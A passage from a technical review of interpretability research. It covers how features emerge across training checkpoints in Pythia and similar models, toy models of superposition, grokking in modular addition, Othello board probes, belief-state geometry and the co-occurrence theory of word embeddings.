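| Context-sensitive | Throughout passages of one type, such as text about computers | 822 | Steps 10,000–100,000 |

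The order fits what researchers know about induction. The attention heads that find the earlier continuation rely on other heads that bring in information about the previous token.

Complexity in general was less closely related to timing. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 emergent latents from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme that appears in varied contexts). The ratings correlated at 0.31 with the training step at which each latent peaked, so timing accounts for only about 10% of the variation in complexity.

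Some latents may appear late in training because the dictionary splits one feature into several. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found a series of latents for long stretches of repeated text, each present for one period of training before another replaced it. From step 2,000 on, almost exactly one of them was present at each checkpoint. A dictionary of 6,144 latents had three of these and a dictionary of 98,304 had eight, so the number that seemed to emerge during training depended on the size of the dictionary.

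Ge and colleagues' penalty levels off for strong latents, which reduces shrinkage. But like the L1 penalty, it treats each checkpoint separately, so two latents that represent the same feature at different checkpoints incur no more penalty than one latent that represents it throughout. Only the limited size of the dictionary discourages this splitting. Ge and colleagues describe splitting as rare and mostly limited to latents that are active very often. Even so, a latent that appears at step 50,000 may represent a feature the model already had at step 5,000.

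### Linking latents to answers

To connect the latents with behaviour, Ge and colleagues used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". They measured how much each latent's activity differed between the sentence and a version with "teacher". To estimate the latent's contribution, they multiplied this difference by the effect of a small change in the latent's activity on the model's preference for the correct verb.

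Latents for plural nouns became important first, followed by latents that recognise phrases such as "near the desk". Three of these phrase latents were each the largest contributor at different points in training. Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that the model replaced parts of its mechanism. But two of the three have nearly the same description, so feature splitting could explain part of the turnover.

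They then ablated the latents with the highest scores. Removing a few dozen disrupted the model's performance at checkpoints throughout training, and keeping only a few dozen usually preserved it. The exception was a task in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the top latents seriously hurt performance on this task, but keeping only them wasn't enough to solve it.

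### Statistics first, then features?

Ge and colleagues divide training into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase. During the statistical phase, the model's predictions quickly matched the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, and its loss approached the lowest value a model could reach using those frequencies alone.

Their second piece of evidence is a measure of how much room the latents take up. For a latent with decoder vector *d*ᵢ, the dimensionality is

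Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ·dⱼ)²

where d̂ᵢ is the same vector scaled to length one. Two perpendicular latents of length one each have a dimensionality of 1, for a total of 2. Three latents at 120 degrees in a plane each have 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and the total is again 2. If all three point the same way, each has 1/3 and the total is only 1.

In both models this total fell and then rose around step 1,000. In Pythia-160M it eventually reached about 70% of the 768 available dimensions. Ge and colleagues suggest that the features present at initialisation are compressed to make room for new ones. The effective rank of Pythia's activations also falls and recovers early in training, but it collapses within the first 128 steps.

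Measurements using labelled data suggest the boundary between the phases is less sharp. In Pythia-410M, a probe for whether a subject is singular or plural improved fastest at around step 300, in the middle of the supposed statistical phase. A crosscoder could easily miss features that are still weak at that point, because its penalty favours setting weak contributions to zero.

### From particular tokens to grammatical categories

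In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used fewer checkpoints and asked which latents matter for subject–verb agreement. They studied versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM with about a billion parameters. They trained each crosscoder on the middle layer of two or three checkpoints, using 16,384 latents.

For Pythia, they chose checkpoints after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. These are steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000, using their rounded figure of 2 million tokens per step. Accuracy on the agreement tests rose from near chance at step 64 to over 90% at step 2,000, so the turning point that Ge and colleagues found occurred during this rise.

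Bayazit and colleagues measure a latent's importance by its indirect effect, which is how much the log odds of the wrong verb relative to the correct one rise when the latent is set to zero. Suppose the model gives the correct verb a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2, and setting the latent to zero changes these to 0.5 and 0.25. The log odds rise from ln(0.2/0.6) = −1.10 to ln(0.25/0.5) = −0.69, so the indirect effect is 0.41. In practice, they estimate the effect from gradients.

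The Relative Indirect Effect (RelIE) is each checkpoint's share of the total, ignoring signs:

RelIE at checkpoint *t* = |IEₜ| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

One latent in the Pythia crosscoder responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students". Its RelIE is 0.02 at step 512, 0.68 at step 2,000 and 0.30 at step 143,000. Indirect effects of 0.01, 0.41 and 0.18 would produce these shares, as would effects a hundred times smaller. The shares also don't show whether the latent helped or hindered the correct answer. A share could fall because the latent weakened or because other latents began to serve the same function.

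Here are five of the latents that Bayazit and colleagues labelled by hand:

| Latent responds to | RelIE at step 512 | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

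Bayazit and colleagues conclude that Pythia first relies on detectors for particular tokens and later on more abstract categories. New latents became important even after accuracy had levelled off. OLMo showed a similar trend over a longer period. The early token detectors may need little learning, since Ge and colleagues found latents for particular tokens at step 0. Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoders don't include that checkpoint, so they can't separate what the model learned by step 512 from what it started with.

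A feature can be strongly present without mattering much to a particular task, and RelIE predicted the effects of ablation better than decoder norms did. Bayazit and colleagues removed important latents one at a time and compared the damage at two checkpoints. On three agreement tests in Pythia, the rank correlation with the ratio of the damage was 0.92 to 0.98 for RelIE and 0.32 to 0.94 for the ratio of decoder norms. The lowest correlation was for steps 64 and 512.

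However, RelIE doesn't avoid the problems with sparsity penalties. These crosscoders use an L1 penalty, and if it shrinks a decoder vector to zero, the latent's indirect effect at that checkpoint is zero too. One latent for compound nouns in scientific writing has RelIE values of 0, 1 and 0 across three checkpoints, which suggests that it mattered only at step 2,000, but a split feature would produce the same pattern. Reconstruction was also worst for the final model, raising the loss by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.03 at step 512.

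Bayazit and colleagues compared the ten most important crosscoder latents for each language in BLOOM after 6, 55 and 341 billion training tokens. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared slightly fewer of these latents at the second checkpoint and many more at the third. Hindi shared fewer, and most of those responded to punctuation or brackets. Some latents, including one for words meaning "boss" in five languages, already mattered at the first checkpoint. Because a crosscoder gives each latent one activity for all checkpoints, it can't show a single French latent becoming multilingual and would have to represent that change with different latents.

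### Matching latents by their activity

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs for four layers and seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They recorded each latent's activity on 20,000 tokens and paired latents from consecutive checkpoints to maximize the total correlation between partners. They kept only pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5.

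A latent counts as a "persistent carrier" if it is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160M had 51 carriers, of which 37 were present by step 1,000, and Pythia-410M had 49, of which 29 were present by then. About a third of the carriers were weakly active at step 0. Stecher and colleagues conclude that a small backbone of features forms in the first 1% of training.

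The definition makes this conclusion more likely. The six checkpoints are at steps 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, so a latent that first appears after step 40,000 can't qualify. The paper also reports that every latent present at all six checkpoints was there by step 1,000, which is true by definition.

Stecher and colleagues tested whether the carriers matter by removing them all at once from all four layers. They compared the resulting rise in loss with the rise from removing each of two control groups of similar size. They used a hierarchy in which a broad latent sits above latents that are active on some of the same tokens. The table gives the rise in loss in nats, with 95% intervals. A rise of 0.90 nats multiplies the typical probability of the correct next token by about 0.41.

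| Latents removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Less persistent latents at the same level of the hierarchy | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Latents at the bottom of the hierarchy, active about as often | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-160M, the intervals for the carriers and the less persistent latents overlap widely, so these figures don't establish that persistence matters there. A paired comparison on the same texts might settle the question. The difference is clear in Pythia-410M, but in that model the latents at the bottom of the hierarchy have a larger effect than the less persistent ones higher up, which doesn't fit the idea that the upper levels matter most.

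The carriers that affect the loss most in Pythia-160M also lack recognisable meanings. Removing the 19 without reasonably clear labels raised the loss by 0.91 nats, though with a very wide interval of 0.06 to 2.55, while removing the other 32 raised it by only 0.001. Many of the 19 respond to text-encoding errors, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, and separators from web pages.

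The SAEs had very little training. The main description implies 256,000 activations per SAE and an appendix gives 128,000, compared with 800 million tokens for Ge and colleagues' crosscoders. The analysis also covered only very common features, because it included only latents active on at least one token in 200. This left 2,408 latents across four layers of the final Pythia-160M. The result is repeatable, since the number of carriers varied by no more than 12% across seeds.

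The method failed in the last layer of Pythia-160M. The number of active latents in that layer fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000. At the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction did more harm than replacing them with their average. Training the SAE on ten times as much data barely increased the number of active latents. The activations themselves had changed, since their effective rank fell from 84 to 28 over the same period. But the language model's loss kept improving, so the disappearance of these latents isn't evidence that the model lost the corresponding features.

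### The unembedding changes too

The studies so far follow activations, but the model's answers also depend on the unembedding, which also changes during training. Suppose the first coordinate of the final activation is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. If the unembedding vector for "are" minus the one for "is" equals (0, 0.1), that coordinate has no effect on the choice of verb. If training changes this difference to (1, 0), the model chooses the correct verb, even with the same activations as before.

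He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found such a delay in Pythia-6.9B. By step 512, a probe could read the subject's number from the final activation almost perfectly, while the model still chose between two verb forms no better than chance. This offers another explanation for why behaviour lags behind probes in other Pythia models. A test score may rise late partly because the unembedding is still learning to use information that the final activation already contains.

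They also decoded activations from one checkpoint with the unembedding from another. For Pythia-1B at step 1,000, the final unembedding raised accuracy on agreement from 80% to 92.5%. When they first rotated the final unembedding to match the current one as closely as possible, accuracy was only 57%, so this gain depended on the matrix's orientation. The evidence from next-token prediction was stronger, because activations from steps 256 and 512 gave better predictions with a later unembedding even after this rotation.

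To follow the unembedding through training, He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to its weights. Each training example is one token's unembedding vector at 32 checkpoints. The method needs no text, and because a token such as "dog" stays the same throughout training, the researchers can match its vectors exactly across checkpoints. In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, several kinds of change coincided between steps 512 and 1,600. The same window appeared in 20 of 21 dictionaries with different settings. OLMo 2 7B changed most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but the pattern was not clearly stronger than chance (p = 0.12).

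The vectors came to reflect word meanings during the same early period. He and colleagues trained probes on the unembedding of Pythia-160M for 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals. Median accuracy rose from 50% at the start of training to 87% at the end, and all 35 categories were readable by step 1,000.

The window includes the end of the learning-rate warm-up, the opening stage in which training steps gradually grow larger. To see whether this explained the timing, He and colleagues trained four models with 31 million parameters. Halving the warm-up didn't change when the latents typically peaked. Changing the learning rate of the unembedding alone did:

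| Learning rate of the unembedding | Step at which the median latent peaked |
|---|---|
| A quarter of normal | 128 |
| Normal | 64 |
| Four times normal | 32 |

The final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. Each setting was run only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the experiment varied training itself, which comparisons of existing checkpoints can't do.

The choice of checkpoints can also change how features appear to develop during training. In He and colleagues' main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of latents peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%. A dictionary can't show a decay that happened before its first checkpoint, so shares of "early" and "late" features are comparable only between studies with similar checkpoints.

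### What counts as the same feature

Each of these methods holds something fixed in order to follow a feature:

| Method | What makes it the same feature | What happens if that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder on activations | One activity per token, shared by all checkpoints | The feature may split into several latents |
| Separate SAEs matched by activity | A correlation of at least 0.5 between consecutive checkpoints | One latent seems to die and another to be born |
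| Crosscoder on the unembedding | One strength per token, shared by all checkpoints | The group of tokens may split into several latents |

These choices affect the claim that a feature's direction changes while its function stays the same. Stecher and colleagues found that the carriers' activity at step 1,000 already resembled their final activity, while their decoder directions had almost nothing in common with the final ones. But they had selected the carriers for stable activity and set no condition on direction. In a crosscoder, a latent's activity is the same at every checkpoint by construction, so only its decoder direction and strength can change. If researchers matched latents by direction instead, they would tend to find stable directions and changing activity.

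To support their claim, Stecher and colleagues replaced each carrier's decoder direction in the final SAE with its direction from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than removing the carriers altogether did, so the old directions were useless to the final model. They also used latents' activity at step 1,000 to predict which would become carriers. Given one future carrier and one other latent, the prediction ranked the carrier higher about 80% of the time. But only four of the 37 latents it ranked highest in Pythia-160M became carriers. The predictor relied heavily on how broadly a latent was active, and broad activity may also make a latent easier to match.

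Neither test rules out the SAEs as a source of the turning. Two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint can give latents with similar activity but different directions, especially after so little training. Researchers could measure this by training two SAEs on one checkpoint, matching their latents by activity, and calculating the cosines between matched latents. If the typical cosine were 0.9, a cosine near zero between checkpoints would be good evidence that the model had changed, but if it were 0.3, most of the apparent turning could come from the SAEs.

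Other evidence suggests that some of the turning is real. Probe directions in BERT also turned during training, although a probe can turn because the noise around a concept has changed. He and colleagues found that the main directions in the Pythia unembedding, where no matching is necessary, moved most in the interval ending at step 256 or 512.

Even if the features' directions really change during training, the relationships between concepts may stay the same, because all the features may have rotated together. Comparing the Gram matrices of the same features at two checkpoints would show whether their arrangement had changed.

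## Small models whose true features are known

When a latent changes direction or splits between two Pythia checkpoints, it's hard to tell whether the model or the dictionary changed, because nobody knows the model's true features. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small networks on artificial data whose features they choose. They can then check both their detectors and their theories of geometry against those known features.

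### Packing features into too few dimensions

In the toy model that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition, each input is a list of *n* numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* compresses the list to *m* numbers, and its transpose expands it again:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column *i* of *W* is the direction for feature *i*. Training minimises the squared error on every feature, weighted by the feature's importance.

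With two features and one dimension, we can work out by hand when sharing the dimension lowers the expected loss. Suppose the features are equally important and each is active with probability q = 1 − S. The network could store the first feature perfectly and always output the average value for the second, which gives an expected loss of q/3 − q²/4. Or it could give the features opposite directions, 1 and −1. Errors then occur only when both are active, and the expected loss is q²/3.

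| Probability that each feature is active | Loss if the network drops one feature | Loss if the features share the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

If the two features are equally important, sharing is better whenever *q* is below 4/7. But if the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, then at *q* = 0.5 dropping it gives a loss of 0.010, while sharing gives 0.046. In trained networks, Elhage and colleagues found sharp boundaries between these arrangements as they varied sparsity and importance.

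"Toy Models of Superposition" trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

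"Toy Models of Superposition" measured each feature's dimensionality in a model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Ge and colleagues later measured the same quantity in Pythia. The values clustered at a few fractions in the toy model, each matching a regular shape: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an opposite pair and 2/5 for a pentagon. Different shapes lay in perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interfered only with the others in its own shape.

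Correlations between features changed how the network arranged them. Features that were always active together took perpendicular directions if there was room, and otherwise lay side by side. Features that were never active together took opposite directions. When there was too little room for two correlated features, the network merged them into one direction. A detector that finds a single feature there is correct about the network, even though the data contain two.

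The arrangement also changed abruptly during training. In a network whose features all ended up in opposite pairs, the dimensionality of some features jumped between values, and the loss dropped suddenly each time. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many such drops, but they didn't test this. Training can also get stuck in a worse arrangement, so for some of the two-dimensional pictures they trained each network several times and kept the best result. Those shapes are neater than a typical run would produce.

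The shapes may also depend on the small scale. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of network with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time. Narrow networks gave some features vectors of normal length and others vectors of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished them. Above a critical width, no feature had a near-zero vector. The critical width grows roughly in proportion to E ln(n/E), where *n* is the number of features and *E* is the average number active at a time. Here that is 50 × ln 200 ≈ 265, up to a constant factor. Their theory assumes that the vectors point in nearly random directions instead of forming polygons, and it predicts the measured losses well.

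Both studies used features much simpler than those of language. Guo and colleagues' features, for example, were all independent. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) note in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* that the 2022 experiments also assumed unlimited data. Those experiments therefore could not show what happens when a network memorises its training examples.

### Adding numbers on circles

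In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where totals wrap around as on a clock with 113 hours. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised the answers to all of these but did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

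The finished network places each number *a* on several circles. On circle *k* its coordinates are the cosine and sine of 2πka/113, and the circles in use have *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention and multilayer perceptron layers combine the positions of *a* and *b* into the position of *a* + *b*. Each possible answer *c* then gets a score that is approximately a weighted sum of the terms

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

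Every cosine is 1 for the correct answer. A single circle would barely separate it from some wrong answers, since with *k* = 14 an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. With all five circles weighted equally, that wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the correct one scores 5.

Ablations support this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss a lot, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten corresponding directions (a sine and a cosine for each circle) from the perceptron's activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that uniform guessing would give.

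### One geometry, two algorithms

Similar networks can use the same circles differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms and reports sharp switches between them as the network's width and the strength of its attention varied. In the "clock", the network computes the angle of *a* + *b*, as above. In the "pizza", it averages the positions of *a* and *b*. If these are at angles α and β, the average lies on the line through the centre at angle (α + β)/2, at a distance of |cos((α − β)/2)| from the centre. When *a* and *b* are directly opposite each other, the average is the centre, which carries no information about the sum, so the network has to rely on its other circles.

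Finding numbers on a circle therefore doesn't reveal how a network adds them. But McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both algorithms are versions of one more abstract algorithm. Each neuron responds to a set of possible answers, and only the correct answer is in every set. The Chinese remainder theorem works similarly: 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Their theory predicts that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern. So whether two networks have learned the same solution depends partly on how abstractly we describe it.

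Random initial weights help determine which circles a network uses. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron settled on one of the 11 possible frequencies. They prove, for a simplified version of the network, that frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the one with the largest initial size and the best initial alignment between the input and output weights comes to dominate. This explains which frequency each neuron settles on, but *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that such analyses assume frequencies are the right description, and looks to the statistics of the training data to explain why they are.

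### Progress before the jump

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it at earlier checkpoints, using two measures. Restricted loss measures how well the network does when its output keeps only the five key frequencies. Excluded loss measures how well it does on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it stays low as long as the network relies on memorisation.

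| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The network was therefore already relying heavily on the circles to compute its answers thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped. The jump came when the network lost its memorised answers, which had been interfering with the general solution. Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights, seems to drive this process, since the networks never generalised without it or some other form of regularisation. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) simulated a network whose training loss was exactly zero throughout. The network still began to generalise after about 1,000 steps, and it formed circles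 of equal size in perpendicular planes.

Both progress measures can only be computed after training, because they use the frequencies of the finished network. A different task may also need a different measure. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a good sign of progress on addition is that a few frequencies come to dominate the weights, but that a better sign for multiplication is that the weights favour either sines or cosines.

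Yang, whose theory of the feature lottery also covers grokking, proposes a signal that requires no knowledge of the algorithm. It compares how tightly a set of clusters fits the activations with the largest variance among those activations. In a network trained to add modulo 97, the signal crossed its threshold within about 40 steps. By step 100 it indicated the phase that precedes generalisation, some 8,400 steps before test accuracy began to rise. The signal doesn't show how long this delay will last, which depended on weight decay. Doubling the weight decay cut the delay by a little over half, and with no weight decay none of three runs made the transition.

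### The right description of an Othello board

In the Othello experiments, the researchers knew the state of every square, because the list of moves determines the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes could read the board from the model when the stones were labeled "mine" and "yours". Kenneth Li and colleagues had earlier labeled them black and white, and their linear probes did poorly while probes with a nonlinear layer did well, which made it look as if the model encoded the board nonlinearly.

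A small example shows why a linear probe can read a stone's owner but not its colour. Let *m* be 1 if the stone belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The stone is black when (*m*, *t*) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and white when it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Each colour occupies two opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates black from white. A nonlinear probe can find the colour by multiplying *m* by *t*, but this doesn't show that the model computed the colour itself.

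Nanda and colleagues also pushed activations along the mine–yours direction, and the model's predictions of legal moves changed accordingly, so the model used this description to make its predictions.

### Concepts that ordinary prompts don't reveal

A generative model may also be able to vary a concept before its ordinary output shows this ability. In 2024, Core Francisco Park and colleagues trained image generators on simple shapes labelled by colour and size, leaving out some combinations. The training images might include large red, large blue and small red shapes, but no small blue ones. At each checkpoint, they asked for the missing combination and used classifiers to plot the resulting image by colour and size.

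The images first moved towards a combination from the training data, then turned sharply towards the correct one. Around the time of the turn, exaggerating the concept in the prompt's representation or steering the model's internal vectors could already produce the correct combination, but ordinary prompts did so only later. Concepts that changed the images more emerged sooner.

The delay resembles the one He, Shen and colleagues found in Pythia, where the final activation encoded whether a subject was singular or plural before the unembedding could use that information. But the delay here was in image models with only a few concepts, all of which the researchers knew in advance. For an unknown ability, researchers would have no direction to steer along and no correct output to look for.

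### A fractal of beliefs

Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) predicted the geometry they would find in a small transformer before they looked for it. They trained the model on sequences from an artificial process with three hidden states. An ideal observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the current state, but can assign each state a probability and update the probabilities after every token. This set of probabilities is called a belief state.

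Suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B. A emits "a" 80% of the time and "b" 20% of the time, B does the reverse, and after each letter the state switches with probability 0.1. An observer who starts with a 50% belief in A raises it to 80% after seeing "a", then lowers it to 74% to allow for a switch. Again allowing for a switch, a second "a" would raise the belief to about 84%, and a "b" would lower it to about 43%. With three states, each belief is a point in a triangle. For the process that Shai and colleagues chose, plotting the beliefs after all possible sequences gives a fractal.

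They then fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations to the correct beliefs, and the projected activations reproduced the fractal. The fractal became clearer as training progressed. Its fine detail is better evidence than its coarse outline, because beliefs depend mostly on recent tokens, and a network that only remembered those tokens might reproduce the outline. In a second process, some different beliefs lead to the same probabilities for the next token. The transformer's activations still distinguished these beliefs, but the information was spread over several layers. This suggests that the transformer keeps information about later tokens that it doesn't need to predict the next one.

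As with any probe, a good fit doesn't show that the transformer uses the beliefs. For English text, researchers have no list of hidden states from which to calculate the right answer.

### A map learned from a prompt

Researchers can also impose a known structure on a large model. In 2025, Core Francisco Park and colleagues assigned everyday words such as "apple" and "bird" to the points of a grid, and gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of words produced by random steps between neighbouring points. They averaged the model's activations for each word and plotted the averages along their principal components. As the prompt grew longer, the plotted averages formed the grid, and the model got better at naming a valid neighbour. When the researchers placed the days of the week around a ring in scrambled order, the usual order still dominated the leading components, and the new order appeared in later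 ones.

No weights change here, so the features emerge within a single prompt and not through training. Mixing neighbouring words' vectors can also produce such pictures. For example, if eight words on a ring start with perpendicular vectors, and half of each neighbour's original vector is added to every word's vector, then after subtracting the average, the first two principal components arrange the words in a perfect circle, in order, and capture 73% of the variance. If attention simply mixes in the previous word, which is always a neighbour, it could produce much the same picture without the model using a map. Editing a word's position and checking whether the predicted neighbours change would help to separate these explanations.

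### Predicting which combinations fail

If interference matters, a model should have trouble combining concepts whose directions are close. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Concept Search*, first with small transformers trained on SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice". They varied the models' width from 8 to 64 dimensions and the share of distinct commands in the training data from 4% to 80%.

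For each concept, such as "jump", they averaged the activations at that word to get a direction. To score a command, they took the directions for its concepts and summed the absolute cosines between each direction and all the others. The score is the largest of these sums divided by the number of directions. For example, if three directions have pairwise cosines of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the sums are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, so the score is 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27. Computing the score doesn't require running the model on that command.

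Commands with higher scores were harder. Ranking commands by score predicted their difficulty better than a random ranking did in every model whose accuracy was between 20% and 99%. The result also held in larger language models. Lu and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B questions such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, using only questions whose two parts the model could answer separately. When they grouped the questions by score, accuracy and score had a correlation of −0.855. Grouping averages out much of the variation, so the score predicts individual answers less well than this figure suggests. OLMo 7B and Qwen2.5 14B showed similar relationships.

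They also predicted which facts a model would fail to recall in other languages, by comparing the activation for the English question with a subspace for each language. These predictions beat the baseline in every case except Chinese in Qwen, possibly because Qwen learned many facts directly in Chinese. For these tests they first had to subtract the average activation for each prompt type, because otherwise the angles mostly reflected prompt type.

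The angles may not cause the errors. In the toy models, features that occur together tend to take perpendicular directions, so a small angle might just mean that two concepts rarely appeared together in training, leaving the model few examples of how to combine them. Lu and colleagues ruled out co-occurrence as the explanation in SCAN, but Llama's training data isn't public. A more direct test would be to move two concepts apart inside a model and check whether its errors decrease.

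### What carries over to language models

Circles have the best support outside small models because of the experiments on weekdays and months, but it's unknown whether language models use anything like the clock or pizza algorithm.

There is no comparable evidence for pentagons and tetrahedra. To find one in a language model, researchers would need accurate directions for all of the model's features, and absorption in a sparse autoencoder distorts the angles between those directions. If Guo and colleagues' theory applies, the overlaps between directions should be nearly random instead. The theory also implies that a model too narrow for its data leaves the rarest features without any direction, so no detector could find them.

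## Predicting the geometry from statistics of text

Nobody chose the features of English the way researchers choose those of a toy model. Even so, some of the shapes found in language models may follow from how often two words appear near each other, which anyone can count.

The theory is most complete for word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Word2vec, a method for training them, moves a window through a body of text and adjusts the vectors so that words that appear together have larger inner products. In 2014, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg connected this method to a table of co-occurrence statistics. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) exactly solved the training of a close approximation to word2vec in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. Their solution depends only on the word statistics and the training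 settings.

### The co-occurrence matrix and its eigenvectors

Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of *i* and *j*, and let Pᵢ be the probability of word *i*. If the two words occurred independently, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence matrix measures the difference:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

An entry of M is 0 for two words that appear together as often as chance predicts, 0.67 if they do so twice as often, and −2 if they never do. Near chance, it is close to the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ, which is 0.69 when the ratio is 2. Unlike the logarithm, which is minus infinity for pairs that never occur together, the entries of M stay between −2 and 2.

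Training makes the inner product of two words' vectors approximate their entry in M, so the co-occurrence matrix is the target for the embeddings' Gram matrix. The best approximation in a limited number of dimensions uses the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers *v*, one per word, that multiplication by M only rescales:

Mv = λv

The factor λ is its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector is a pattern across the vocabulary, such as positive numbers for royal words and negative ones for commoners, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly co-occurrence follows that pattern. If the eigenvectors are sorted from the largest eigenvalue down, word *i* gets the coordinates

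wᵢ = (√λ₁ v₁(i), √λ₂ v₂(i), …)

A 300-dimensional embedding keeps only the 300 patterns with the largest eigenvalues. So if we can work out the leading eigenvectors for a group of words, we know what shape the group will have.

### Parallelograms from independent attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is royal or common, and male or female. They assume that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently, so the effects multiply.

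Suppose agreeing in royalty multiplies two words' chance rate of co-occurrence by 1.5, and differing multiplies it by 0.5. For gender, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8.

| Word near *man* | Royalty factor | Gender factor | Rate relative to chance | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.59 |
| woman | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| king | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| queen | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.92 |

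Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, with one term for royalty and one for gender. The matrix of logarithms for all four words therefore has only two patterns that distinguish the words. The royalty pattern has an eigenvalue of 2.20, and the gender pattern has an eigenvalue of 0.81. Each word's coordinates are ±0.74 for royalty and ±0.45 for gender, so the words form a rectangle, and *king* − *man* + *woman* exactly equals *queen*.

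Without the logarithm, the parallelogram can fail. The rates themselves have a third pattern, with an eigenvalue of 0.4, that is positive for *man* and *queen* and negative for *woman* and *king*. On this axis *queen* is at 0.32, but *king* − *man* + *woman* comes to −0.95. An embedding with all three patterns would therefore not complete the analogy, though one with only the first two still would. Korchinski and colleagues also got better results with logarithms on a standard set of 19,544 analogy questions, using Wikipedia text.

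The important eigenvalues of real text vary widely. In the attribute theory they can differ, because some attributes affect co-occurrence more than others. Some earlier theories assumed that word meanings spread out evenly in every direction of a hidden space, which would make all these eigenvalues equal.

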